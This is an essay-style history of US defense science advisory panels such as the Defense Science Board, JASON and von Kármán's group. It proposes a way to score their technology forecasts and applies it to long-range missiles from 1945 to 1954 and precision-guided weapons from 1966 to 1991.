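# How well defense science advisory panels have forecast disruptive technologies

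## What the panels are and how a forecast can be scored

Defense science advisory panels are groups of scientists, engineers and executives, most of them from outside government, who give the US armed forces technical advice. They date back to 1944, when General Henry Arnold of the Army Air Forces asked the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán what science would make possible in air warfare. Panels have since written on subjects including missiles, guided bombs, computer security and artificial intelligence, and many of their reports contain forecasts. Many of the dates in those forecasts have now passed, so readers can compare the forecasts with what happened.

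Most of the groups are standing panels, which persist between studies. A commission, by contrast, answers one question and dissolves.

### The panels

| Panel | Began | Who picks the members | Who pays | Who sets the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) | 1944, as von Kármán's group; permanent from 1946 | The Pentagon | The Air Force | Air Force leaders |
| Naval Research Advisory Committee | 1946; ended in 2019 | The Pentagon | The Navy | Navy leaders |
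| Defense Science Board (DSB) | 1956 | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | The Pentagon | The same two officials and the under secretary for research |
| JASON | 1960 | Its own members | Government agencies, by contract | The agencies, in negotiation with JASON |
| Army Science Board | 1977 | The Pentagon | The Army | Army leaders |
| Standing boards of the National Academies | Naval board 1974, Army board 1982 | The Academies | The agency that wants the study | The agency and the Academies together |

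The Defense Science Board (DSB) was formed because the Hoover Commission, which reviewed the organization of the executive branch in the 1950s, wanted a standing committee of scientists to look regularly at new knowledge for its use in "radically new weapons systems". Looking ahead was therefore part of the board's job from the start. According to the DSB's history of its first sixty years, the board first met on September 20, 1956, with 25 members. Eighteen held their seats because of another post, such as the chair of a Pentagon technical panel or the directorship of the National Science Foundation. The other seven came from the scientific community at large.

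The Defense Science Board's *DSB Charter*, filed in May 2022, allowed at most 40 members, unpaid apart from travel expenses, on terms of one to four years. It put the running cost at about $3.7 million a year. Pentagon staff and senior officials suggested names. The official who supervised the board narrowed the list, the under secretary for research and engineering reviewed it with the Pentagon's White House liaison, and the secretary or deputy secretary made the final choice, based partly on the subjects they expected to send the board. The Pentagon therefore chose both the questions and the people who would answer them. The DSB kept this arrangement until the War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced the board's merger into a new one.

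The boards of the individual services work in much the same way. The Department of Defense limited the Army's board to 20 members and had it cover subjects from science to logistics and business management. When the Department of Defense (2014) renewed the charter of an Air Force advisory board, it still required the secretary or deputy secretary of defense to approve subcommittee members.

JASON differs from the other panels. About 20 atomic physicists, mostly theorists, formed it in January 1960 to advise on nuclear matters, and its own management has invited every new member since. Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, counted 30 to 40 members, mostly prominent academics, all with top-secret clearances. They spent six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, working on questions from five to ten government agencies. The questions must be specific, the answers must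 rest on equations and arguments from first principles, and JASON stays out of policy. Members earned $850 a day in 2004, perhaps a tenth of what they could have earned from industry.

This independence has twice nearly ended the group. In late 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. According to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor After DARPA Cancels Contract*, the members refused because they judged that the three fell short of the group's standards, and DARPA abruptly cancelled JASON's contract after 42 years of support. Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) reported that a higher Pentagon office gave JASON a $3.3 million contract in May 2002.

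In March 2019, the Pentagon dropped the umbrella contract through which other agencies had ordered JASON studies. It would not explain the decision to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The federation's *JASON Abides* recounts that Congress told the Pentagon to keep using JASON, and that the House added $3 million for overhead when the Pentagon requested no money for JASON. Lobner, who followed both groups, notes that the Navy's committee was not rescued in this way.

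The National Academy of Sciences, a private society with a congressional charter from 1863, appoints a new committee for each study under one of its standing boards. An agency may not use a committee's advice if the agency managed or controlled that committee. The Academy has to publish the members' names, invite comment on them, and name the main outside reviewers after publishing the report. These steps take time, and Finkbeiner observes that Academy reports can take years and that the Academy prefers unclassified work.

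### The advisory committee law and the public record

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, after a House inquiry into the growing number of advisory groups called for a common federal policy. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 committees under the act in fiscal year 2023. The current text, U.S. Congress' *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), covers groups that an agency sets up or uses for advice, unless every member is a government employee. A group needs a charter before it can meet, and its membership must be balanced "in terms of the points of view represented". It must announce its meetings, keep minutes and open its records to inspection. A group that an agency created lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. For a panel like the Defense Science Board (DSB), a government officer must call or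 approve every meeting and approve its agenda.

The act has large exceptions. An agency head can close a meeting by giving written reasons, and this is common for defense panels. Academy committees come under the separate rules described above. The act also excludes groups that the executive branch does not actually manage or control, which appears to include JASON.

The act requires a reply only when a committee that advises the president publishes its report. The administration then has a year to tell Congress what it proposes to do, or why it will do nothing. The DSB advised the secretary of defense, so the act did not require anyone to answer its reports.

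These rules are now the subject of a lawsuit. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up a panel called Project Meridian to study future battlefields and identify the weapons they will require, with findings due on January 28, 2027. Three watchdog groups allege, in the Project On Government Oversight's *Complaint* (2026), that the Pentagon published no charter, met behind closed doors, and filled the panel with people who stand to profit, including Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey. On November 16 the groups asked the court to halt the panel's work and preserve its records, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders* (2026). The dispute is mostly about conflicts of interest, but without published records, nobody outside the Pentagon will be able to check in 2040 what the panel expected.

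The act is also a large part of why the public record is mostly American. It provides for at least eight copies of every committee report to go to the Library of Congress, subject to the exemptions in freedom-of-information law, so outsiders can read advice that is decades old. Britain has comparable groups. Finkbeiner mentions the Blackett Group, which advises the Ministry of Defence and whose members the ministry helps to choose. But officials write most of what Britain publishes about future war, mainly in the ministry's *Global Strategic Trends* series. NATO's research organization has issued similar surveys, such as *Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040*. Staff wrote these publications, not outside panels, and they look so far ahead that it is too early to judge most of their claims.

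### One study from start to finish

In 2014 the Pentagon asked the DSB to study autonomy, a machine's capacity to choose its own course of action toward a goal. In the terms of reference, the sponsor's written statement of the question, the Pentagon asked the board to identify the scientific, engineering and policy problems in the way of "greater operational use of autonomy across all warfighting domains" (quoted in Zenko, *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*). The Pentagon assumed that more autonomy was desirable and did not ask when anything would happen. An earlier DSB task force on autonomy had similar instructions, including a request to find openings for "more aggressive application of autonomy" (Murphy and Shields 2012, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*).

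Ruth David and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general, led the new group. DSB task forces include both board members and other experts. This one heard briefings on a sample of Pentagon programs, then met for its summer session. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* (2015) listed the session for August 17 to 28 in Irvine, California, closed to the public. The group sent its final report, the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), to the board's chairman, Craig Fields, on June 9, 2016. Fields endorsed every recommendation and urged their "soonest adoption".

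The report became public on August 1, about two years after the question was posed. In an accompanying statement quoted by Inside Defense, a trade news service, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, Frank Kendall, wrote that adversaries were rapidly developing autonomous systems and that the United States had to exploit autonomy to keep its edge. Kendall was welcoming the report more than responding to it.

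At least one other DSB study has had a more thorough follow-up. In 2023 Congress's audit office, the GAO, checked what the Pentagon had done about each of the board's February 2018 recommendations on software and reported the results in *DOD Software Acquisition Reform*. Most of the recommendations for faster software buying, from the DSB and a sister board, were still pending, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Lags on Software-Buying Reforms, GAO says* (2023). An audit like this establishes whether the sponsor took the advice, but it doesn't test whether the panel judged the future correctly, and no official has the standing job of finding that out.

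### What makes a technology disruptive

*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) distinguishes emerging technologies from disruptive ones. The National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, produced the study for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. An emerging technology is coming into view, while a disruptive technology causes a discontinuity, sometimes so sharp that existing infrastructure falls out of use. The same invention can be emerging for years before anyone sees what it will disrupt. People underrated how much the jet engine would change and did not foresee the market for the World Wide Web. The improvised roadside bomb combined parts that everybody already understood.

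For military purposes, a technology is disruptive if it makes an established weapon, force or way of fighting obsolete, or compels the other side to reorganize around it. The roadside bomb meets this definition even though it involves almost no new science, while a somewhat faster fighter aircraft does not.

The committee concluded that a technology is often disruptive because few experts expected it to mature when it did, or because they misjudged its uses. Methods that need experts to agree are therefore badly suited to finding such technologies. This is awkward for advisory panels, because their experts have usually agreed on what the report says.

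### Four kinds of statement

Panel reports rarely distinguish description from prediction. The 2016 autonomy study is a typical example, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* quotes the relevant lines. The board wrote that autonomy "has attained a 'tipping point' in value", a claim about the present that evidence from 2016 could in principle settle. It also wrote that autonomy "will deliver substantial operational value" across a widening range of missions, a prediction with no date or measure. It added that adversaries had access to the same rapid advances, which in context is a warning that harm will follow unless the sponsor acts. The board also advised the Pentagon to run pilot projects, a recommendation that can be judged wise or foolish but can't be scored as a forecast.

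Only a dated forecast, one that names a development and a time, can be fully scored. Its horizon is the number of years between the writing and that date. The National Research Council distinguishes "visions" from "signposts". A vision is a loosely described future state, such as the end of the gasoline engine in passenger cars. A signpost is an event that anyone could recognize, such as a battery on sale that beats gasoline on energy per kilogram, energy per liter and price. Committees have a reason to prefer visions, since a missed signpost can embarrass them.

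The same committee would have objected to keeping score at all. It held that a forecast should be judged by the value of its insights and "not by how many accurate predictions" it contains. This is partly right, since a correct forecast about a trivial matter is worth little, and one that is wrong by five years may still have prompted sensible preparation. But usefulness is much harder to check than accuracy, and the panel and its sponsor, who are best placed to judge it, both have reason to think well of the work. An insight that rests on a false expectation can also lead to a great deal of money being misspent.

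### How to score a forecast

Suppose a panel forecasts in 1990 that half of the army's supply trucks will drive themselves by 2000. The forecast is a hit if about half of them do so in or near 2000, and a false alarm if the trucks still have drivers. If self-driving trucks reach the forecast share in 2015, a reader can then change the score from false alarm to right direction but wrong date. A miss is an important development that the forecast left out. For example, the panel would have a miss if small drones carried much of the army's supplies by 2000 and it had never mentioned them.

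The size of a delay belongs next to the label, because being fifteen years late on a ten-year horizon is a much worse error than being two years late, and the longer delay would have done more harm to an army that had stopped training drivers. A forecast without a date can earn credit only for direction. Misses are the hardest to count, because it is always possible to find another one in hindsight. It is fair to count only developments that fell within a panel's terms of reference. False alarms and misses have to be read together, since a panel that predicts nothing never raises a false alarm. Researchers who measure accuracy over large sets of forecasts need finer rules, but the four labels are enough for single cases.

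### Obstacles to scoring

Much of the record is secret. Finkbeiner put the classified share of JASON's studies at half to three quarters, and JASON does not formally track what became of any of them. The DSB's public record is also incomplete. Inside Defense's *Key Issues* reported that in June 2018 the Pentagon ordered a study of how to counter enemy autonomous systems, including the implications of advances in AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Science Board* includes only an executive summary of that study, from September 2020, in its list of public reports. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) announced a three-day closed meeting of the DSB's successor in May 2026. Outsiders can therefore read only a selected sample, and it is unclear how the selection biases it. Panels may be bolder or better informed in secret, and agencies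 may release the reports that flatter them, so we can infer little about the unreleased reports from a hit rate for the public ones.

Vague wording is a more ordinary problem. The board's phrase "an increasingly broad spectrum" of missions could mean two new missions or two hundred, so the same forecast can count as a hit on a generous reading and a false alarm on a strict one. The best protection is for the scorer to choose a reading, based on the panel's own words and the technology of its day, before looking at what happened. Some sentences will still be untestable and should not be scored.

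The panels also advise one of the largest buyers of technology in the world, so a forecast can bring about its own success. The Pentagon developed the satellite navigation system GPS for military needs, and civilians began using it before it was complete. If a panel had predicted such a system and urged the Pentagon to pay for it, its arrival would have been evidence of influence at least as much as of foresight. Negative forecasts are also hard to score, because when an agency cancels a device that JASON called unworkable, the cancelled project can't show whether JASON was right. JASON's members "speculate", in Finkbeiner's word, that such advice has saved the government billions, and anyone else can do little more than speculate too. Better evidence comes from cases where rivals or private companies pursued a technology without the panel's advice.

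Warnings are the hardest forecasts to score, because a successful warning can prevent the event that would have confirmed it. If a panel says that intruders could shut down a command network and the Pentagon repairs the network, the lack of an attack looks the same as a false alarm. Scoring a warning therefore requires finding out whether the sponsor acted. Audits of neglected recommendations help with this, though the auditors probably did not have that use in mind. Events are a reasonable test of the warning if the Pentagon did nothing. But if it acted and no attack came, we can't tell from the outcome alone whether the warning was right.

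## Long-range missiles, 1945 to 1954

In 1945 von Kármán's group, the forerunner of the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB), gave General Arnold two reports on the future of air warfare. Arnold had asked for a guide to the next 10 to 20 years of research. Von Kármán submitted the first report, *Where We Stand*, on August 22, and the second, *Toward New Horizons*, followed on December 15. *Prophecy Fulfilled* (Gorn 1994) reprints the first report and the summary volume of the second. The Air Force admired the reports enough to commission a similar study, which the SAB completed in 1995.

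### What von Kármán's group expected

The group drew heavily on German research. Its members reached Germany in May 1945 and interviewed Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the V-2 rocket. The V-2 was a ballistic missile, so its engine burned only at the start of the flight and it then coasted along an arc. The Germans had calculated that wings would extend its range from about 250 miles to about 400, and that a winged version on top of a large booster could travel about 3,000 miles. Von Kármán's group accepted these results and concluded that engineers could develop a transoceanic rocket.

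The group recommended two kinds of pilotless, winged intercontinental weapon. One was a rocket that would climb far into the outer atmosphere, and the other was a jet that would fly 2,500 to 3,000 miles at about twice the speed of sound. These weapons would take over "a part, if not all," of the bomber's work against distant targets.

The group also expected radar, radio navigation and heat detectors to let aircraft operate in darkness and cloud. Loran, a radio system in which a receiver compares the arrival times of pulses from pairs of ground stations, already had a range of up to 1,400 miles over water at night, with errors of 0.1 to 10 miles. The group thought this was the most promising way to guide large numbers of pilotless aircraft.

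Few of these statements specify a date. *Toward New Horizons* set six goals for the next ten years, but these are closer to recommendations than to forecasts. The table below compares the goals with what had happened by 1955, and all the other statements with what had happened by 1965, the end of the period Arnold asked about.

| What the group expected | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic flight (goal for 1955) | The X-1 research aircraft broke the sound barrier in 1947; supersonic fighters were in service by 1955 | Hit |
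| Unmanned weapons with ranges of several thousand miles | The American Atlas and the Soviet R-7 entered service in 1959 | Hit |
| Wings on those weapons | Atlas and the R-7 had none; the winged types failed or served briefly | False alarm |
| Automatic and remote-controlled fighters and bombers (goal for 1955) | The Air Force had one short-range pilotless bomber; its fighters still had pilots | Hit on a generous reading, false alarm on a strict one |
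| Flying and fighting in any weather (goal for 1955) | Radar and radio aids made blind flying routine, but bad weather still grounded aircraft | Right direction, goal not reached |
| Nuclear engines for pilotless aircraft | None entered service | False alarm |
| No nuclear engines for manned aircraft "for a very long time" | None entered service | Hit |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Much Can Missiles Really Do?* listed two operational Air Force missiles in September 1956. They were the Matador, a winged jet with a range of about 600 miles, and the Falcon, which fighters fired at other aircraft.

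The group was better at judging what would become possible than at picking the design, and its preference for wings may have done harm. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* recounts that when budgets fell in 1947, the Air Force cancelled the MX-774, its only ballistic missile project of intercontinental range, and kept winged missiles such as the Snark. Gainor (2011), in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, notes that the surviving projects resembled the ones von Kármán had promoted. The Snark was operational for only four months, in 1961. The Navaho, a supersonic winged missile much like the group's second design, never entered service, although its rocket engine technology was useful for Atlas. Von Kármán's report was not the only reason for the choice of winged missiles, since many engineers at the time also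 thought that jets were the easier route to long range.

The group's correct forecasts also deserve somewhat less credit, since some came true because the group had recommended the technology. An Air University history of Arnold and von Kármán credits postwar Air Force leaders with supporting the reports' detailed suggestions and building them into the service. The intercontinental missile is a better test, because the Soviet Union developed one without the group's advice.

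### Vannevar Bush's objections

Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office, was the best-known skeptic. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that nobody knew how to send a rocket 3,000 miles and land it precisely on a target such as a city. He expected this to remain impossible for many years and wished the public would leave such weapons out of its thinking.

Accuracy was a real problem for long-range missiles. Hugh Dryden, von Kármán's scientific deputy, estimated in *Toward New Horizons* that the V-2 could strike within ten miles of a target 200 miles away. If the error grew in proportion to the range, a 5,000-mile missile could miss by 250 miles.

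Bush's other objection was cost. In *Modern Arms and Free Men* (1949), in a passage reprinted in *Origins of the USAF Space Program 1945-1956*, he wrote that the long-range missile "would never stand the test of cost analysis" and that a country that used it in quantity would exhaust its own economy long before the enemy's.

Heavy warheads made the missile even more expensive because they needed a much larger rocket. The MX-774 was supposed to carry a 5,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. General Bernard Schriever, who later ran the Atlas program, told Congress that a missile designed in 1951 would have weighed about a million pounds and needed seven engines. The Atlas that eventually flew weighed about a quarter as much and had three engines.

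Bush's 1945 forecast that intercontinental missiles were many years away was fairly accurate, since the first ones flew twelve years later, in 1957. But his advice to stop thinking about them was poor, and the claim in his 1949 book that they would never be worth their cost was wrong within a decade. He also argued in the book that the Soviet system was ill suited to pioneering work, but the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August of that year.

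### How a new warhead changed the calculation

The bombs of 1945 got their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A thermonuclear bomb uses a fission explosion to make light atoms fuse, and can release hundreds of times as much energy. The United States exploded the first one on November 1, 1952, with a yield of 10.4 megatons, equal to 10.4 million tons of TNT. The device weighed 82 tons, so no missile could have carried it. But in March 1953 the mathematician John von Neumann and the physicist Edward Teller told an SAB meeting that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could yield one megaton. This was about fifty times the yield of the fission warhead the Air Force had planned for Atlas.

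Greater yield makes accuracy less important, though the gain is smaller than it sounds. The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of distance. The distance R at which the blast still reaches a given pressure therefore grows with the cube root of the yield W:

R₂ / R₁ = (W₂ / W₁)^(1/3)

Suppose a bomb of 20 kilotons (20,000 tons of TNT) destroys a certain target from up to 1 mile away. A one-megaton bomb has 50 times the yield. The cube root of 50 is about 3.7, so the larger bomb destroys the same target from up to about 3.7 miles away.

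This greatly affects cost. Suppose half of all missiles land within 10 miles of the aim point and the misses scatter around it in a bell curve. The chance that a missile lands within R miles, close enough to count as a hit, is then 1 − 0.5^((R/10)²), which is about 0.7% for the smaller bomb and 9% for the larger. An attacker would need about 145 missiles per hit with the smaller bomb and about 11 with the larger. Bush's cost objection could therefore be right for fission warheads but wrong for thermonuclear ones, even if guidance did not improve.

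Von Kármán's group had used the same reasoning in 1945, when it wrote that the atomic bomb's zone of damage "diminishes the required precision". But the group did not anticipate how far yields would rise. *Toward New Horizons* suggested research on nuclear reactions other than fission, but as a possible way to make smaller bombs.

### From the SAB panel to the Teapot Committee

Schriever, then a colonel, was at the March 1953 meeting to discuss a bomber. He realized that the new warhead would suit a missile and visited von Neumann at Princeton in May to make sure he had understood. Trevor Gardner, the Air Force secretary's assistant for research, made the same trip twelve days later. The SAB then had its nuclear weapons panel, which von Neumann chaired, study the question between June and October. The panel confirmed the prediction of a light warhead and advised the Air Force to relax the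 accuracy required of Atlas.

Gardner wanted a broader review of the missile program. The Air Staff, the service's headquarters staff, wanted the SAB to run it, but Gardner got approval for a separate committee of eleven, again under von Neumann. Its formal name was the Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee and its code name was Teapot. One subgroup examined the Snark, another the Navaho and a third Atlas, and the committee judged that Atlas had the best prospects. It reported on February 10, 1954. Two days earlier RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, had published a similar study by the physicist Bruno Augenstein, who had finished the work in November 1953 and briefed the committee on it in December. Gainor gives the figures from both:

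| | Earlier plan | RAND | Teapot Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead weight | 3,000 pounds | 1,500 pounds | 1,500 pounds |
| Accuracy required | 1,500 feet | 3,000 feet | 2 to 3 nautical miles (about 12,000 to 18,000 feet) |
| Missile ready | About 1965 | Before 1960 | 6 to 8 years, or 1960 to 1962 |

Atlas made its first successful flight on December 17, 1957, according to the U.S. Space Force, and entered service in 1959. RAND's date was therefore right, and the Teapot Committee's was slightly too late. Both dates depended on the Air Force giving the missile more money and a higher priority, and the Teapot Committee's also depended on a new organization to manage it. On March 19, 1954, the Air Force secretary ordered the service to carry out Gardner's plan, which called for $1.5 billion over five years. The dates were partly estimates of what a determined sponsor could achieve, so we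 can learn little from them about when the missile would have arrived without one.

The cube-root rule explains only part of the change in required accuracy. A fiftyfold increase in yield justifies relaxing the requirement from 1,500 feet to about 5,500 feet. Yield alone would justify the Teapot Committee's figures only if the new warhead were 500 to 1,800 times as powerful as the old one. The earlier requirement was probably stricter than necessary for attacking a city. The MX-774, designed for a fission warhead, only had to land within a mile of its target.

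Gardner already favored ballistic missiles when he chose the committee's members, and he later recalled picking people who he hoped could win over skeptical officers. Two of them, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, owned the company contracted to support the committee's work. Neil Sheehan, Schriever's biographer, thinks Gardner essentially wanted eminent scientists to confirm that the missile was feasible. These are good reasons to distrust the committee's forecast in advance, but it turned out to be slightly cautious.

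Only the SAB, including its nuclear weapons panel, was a standing advisory body. Von Kármán's group was still temporary when it wrote its reports, and the Teapot Committee was a temporary commission. RAND was a permanent research organization with its own staff, and Bush spoke for himself. The SAB contributed mainly by bringing weapons scientists and Air Force officers together while the news about warheads was fresh. The Teapot Committee then used the news to draw up a schedule. Von Neumann had a role in both bodies, so it is hard to say how much it mattered that one was standing and the other temporary.

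Historians disagree about how much the warhead mattered. Edmund Beard called it a "false issue", arguing that light fission bombs already looked feasible in 1948 and that the Air Staff resisted missiles regardless. Gainor replies that the key idea behind the thermonuclear bomb dates only from 1951, and that Beard overlooks how much more powerful it was than any fission bomb. Gainor's case is stronger on the engineering, because a light fission warhead would still have needed far better guidance. The thermonuclear warhead made the missile worth building, but rivalry between the services probably also affected how quickly the Air Force acted. Gainor reports that some Air Force commanders backed the plan in March 1954 partly because they feared losing the missile to the Army.

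### Is a forecast only as good as its least certain input?

In 1949, forecasts about intercontinental missiles depended on at least three things that were very uncertain: the weight and power of the warhead, the accuracy of guidance, and whether a warhead could survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere. The weight and power of warheads then improved dramatically. The prospects for surviving re-entry also improved dramatically after Julian Allen, an engineer at a government aeronautics laboratory, worked out in 1952 that a blunt warhead would survive better than a pointed one. A blunt body pushes a shock wave ahead of it, and much of the heat goes into the air instead of the warhead. Dryden later said that Allen's idea and the light thermonuclear bomb had together turned the missile from "a practical impossibility to a virtual certainty".

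Guidance had no breakthrough in the early 1950s comparable to the one in warheads. It was the least certain input to the Teapot Committee's forecast, but it did not make the forecast date very uncertain, because the new warhead allowed much larger misses. Atlas's radio guidance later performed well within the relaxed accuracy requirement.

The rule therefore needs a qualification, because an uncertain input limits a forecast only to the extent that the conclusion depends on it, and a change in one input can make another matter much less. Bush's conclusion depended heavily on how much explosive power a missile could carry per pound, yet he stated it unconditionally. He could have written that the missile would not be worth building until a one-ton warhead could yield about a megaton. That forecast would have been just as skeptical in 1949, and the Air Force would have known which development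 should make it reconsider.

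## Precision-guided weapons, 1966 to 1991

A thermonuclear warhead can miss by miles and still destroy a city, but a conventional bomb usually has to land within yards of a tank or a bridge to destroy it. This gave the US armed forces a strong reason to want precision munitions, weapons guided accurately enough that one or a few can destroy a target that would otherwise take many unguided ones. JASON touched on the problem in 1966, and the DSB studied it in 1968 and 1976. The Gulf War of 1991 was the first large test of the resulting weapons.

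### JASON's barrier across the Ho Chi Minh Trail

In the summer of 1966, JASON looked for a way to stop North Vietnam from sending troops and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and footpaths through Laos. In *An Insider's Account*, Deitchman recalls devising the basic scheme with five JASON members in one afternoon. The group then spent the summer session on the details. *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) set them out that August. Four of its authors later won Nobel Prizes in physics.

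The barrier had two parts. To stop troops on foot, aircraft would scatter small mines and aspirin-sized noisemakers over a mountainous strip about 100 kilometers long and 20 deep. The noisemakers would go off underfoot without hurting anyone in shoes. Microphones hanging from parachutes in the treetops would pick up the bangs from about 200 feet away and radio them to a patrol aircraft, whose crew would call in an air strike. To stop trucks, aircraft would drop microphones about a mile apart along the roads, where they could pick up an engine from 2,000 feet.

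The group planned to drop 100,000 noisemakers per square kilometer and calculated that a person walking across would then have about a 5% chance of not setting any off. This figure is e⁻³, the probability of stepping on none when walkers step on three on average.

The first version used no guided weapons. Strike aircraft would drop cluster bombs, canisters that each scatter about 600 bomblets over a circle some 800 feet across, because nobody could locate the trucks or aim the bombs precisely enough to use a weapon that covered a smaller area. Achieving the same effect with ordinary 750-pound bombs would have taken about 200 times as many bombs and flights. Even with cluster bombs, the group aimed to destroy only about 30% of the moving targets, and assumed that the North Vietnamese would not keep coming if they suffered those losses.

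The same paper did make a case for guidance in later versions. It suggested adapting the Walleye, a bomb with a television camera in its nose, to plant mines in roads. The paper said the Walleye would look expensive next to an unguided bomb, but would probably be the better value once the Pentagon counted the unguided bombs that missed the road by 200 or 300 feet. Later advocates of precision munitions made much the same economic argument.

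Deitchman and his co-authors put the barrier's operating cost at about $800 million a year, which would buy 20 million mines and 10,000 cluster bombs a month. They thought the first version could be ready about a year after approval, but feared that the North Vietnamese would learn to cope with it within months by sweeping the mines, sending trucks one at a time, or moving supplies by bicycle and porter. The most effective response would probably be to use false signals to lure aircraft toward anti-aircraft guns. The group thought the barrier worth building only if the Pentagon kept improving it, since it set "a technical system against highly determined and ingenious human beings". It also warned that success would be hard to measure, because supplies already in the South could hide the effect for months.

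Defense Secretary Robert McNamara liked the idea of a barrier. In October 1966, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White*, he told President Johnson that bombing North Vietnam had not affected infiltration, and proposed a barrier costing about $1 billion. Admiral Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, had already objected, doubting that it "would impede infiltration, even initially", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*.

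The military never finished the fence and minefields planned for the eastern end. The sensor system in Laos, eventually called Igloo White, operated from around the end of 1967 until early 1973. Aircraft relayed signals from several thousand sensors to computers at a base in Thailand, an arrangement JASON had suggested for later versions.

The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged more than 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970 to 1971, more than some US officials believed North Vietnam owned. Reconnaissance photographs showed far fewer wrecks. Crews attacking at night often could not tell a destroyed truck from one that had stopped or had only superficial damage. The Air Force suggested that the enemy was removing the wrecks, but skeptics doubted this. Enough supplies still got through for North Vietnam to invade the South with hundreds of tanks in the spring of 1972.

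### From the 1968 panel to laser-guided bombs

The Defense Science Board (DSB) reviewed the air war while Igloo White was still new. Its *Report of the Panel on Tactical Aircraft* (1968) called air power as used in Vietnam "a very inefficient way of performing interdiction", meaning cutting off an enemy's supplies. The panel, which met for two weeks at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, had no figures on the effect of the bombing, but it knew that traffic on the roads south had grown from occasional movements to heavy flows. Attacks on well-defended targets were also wasteful, because sometimes fewer than a fifth of the aircraft in the area were there to bomb the target and the rest had to protect the attacking aircraft.

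The panel wanted guided missiles that aircraft could launch from three distances: 3 to 5 miles, 20 to 50 miles, and 200 to 500 miles. It recommended a cruise missile, a small pilotless jet flying just below the speed of sound, for the longest range. It also wanted radar that could pick out moving vehicles, and a single coordinate grid for locating troops and targets and for directing aircraft and missiles. It chose Loran, the radio system that von Kármán's group had favored in 1945, to provide the grid. These were undated recommendations, so they can't count as correct forecasts, but they describe much of what the United States later built.

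The Air Force began working on a laser-guided bomb in 1965, before either JASON or the DSB took up the subject. A crew member points a laser at the target, and a sensor on the bomb's nose detects the reflected light and moves the fins to steer the bomb toward the target. The guidance kit fits on an ordinary bomb, which keeps the price down. North Vietnam's Thanh Hoa Bridge had survived more than 800 flights against it before a small group of fighters put it out of action on May 13, 1972, mostly with laser-guided bombs.

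This success encouraged people who wanted an alternative to nuclear weapons. From 1973 to 1975, DARPA and the Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons, paid for the Long Range Research and Development Planning Program. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter was its leading figure. The participants concluded that conventional weapons accurate enough to land almost exactly on their targets might take over some tasks then reserved for nuclear weapons. They were part of a temporary commission, not a standing panel, and reached this conclusion before the DSB did its best-known work on the subject.

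### The 1976 summer study

In August 1976 a Defense Science Board task force met in San Diego to consider how NATO could stop a conventional invasion of West Germany. The board's *Conventional Counterforce Against a Pact Attack* (1977) states that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had three tanks for every NATO tank.

The task force analyzed this advantage with a model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester had published in 1916. In the model, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still fighting. The strength S of a force then depends on the effectiveness E of each weapon and the square of the number of weapons N:

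S = E × N²

A side with three times as many tanks is therefore nine times as strong, so the smaller side needs tanks nine times as effective to break even. The task force found it hard to imagine a tank that much better than its rival. But the square can also help the defender. If better command brings 30% more weapons into a fight and makes each one 20% more effective, the defender's strength slightly more than doubles (1.2 × 1.3² ≈ 2.03).

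The task force acknowledged that real armies are not two uniform groups shooting at each other, but it believed the basic mechanism still applied. It concluded that NATO should find Warsaw Pact forces with radar, direct its own units from a shared picture of the battle, and attack the tanks on the roads before they could fire.

The task force was more cautious about the weapons. It wrote that precision munitions had worked in Vietnam and the Middle East, but that central Europe had worse weather, more hills and heavier air defenses, and NATO would have to destroy large numbers of vehicles quickly. Vehicles covered so little of a road that a single large unguided weapon would rarely hit one. Scattered bomblets would hit more often but do less damage.

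The task force proposed a missile that would release many small munitions, each with its own sensor and steering. It estimated that each munition delivered would cost about $9,400, including a share of an $80,000 carrier, and asked for more money to settle "the critical questions of technical feasibility and cost".

The task force was more confident about the rest of the system. It judged that the technology for managing the battle was available and that most of the necessary sensors existed at least as laboratory models. It gave no date for the finished system. Army and Air Force equipment would have to work together, and the task force did not think the Pentagon's existing arrangements could manage that. Solomon Buchsbaum, the board's chairman, told the defense secretary that it would require his personal involvement.

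Much of this was already under discussion elsewhere. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a DARPA-commissioned history, traces the main concept to the agency's own staff. In 1975 Leland Strom, a DARPA radar expert, proposed using one radar to track both a group of tanks and the missile aimed at them. DARPA then had Lincoln Laboratory, a research center at MIT, work out a complete design. The 1976 task force backed that design.

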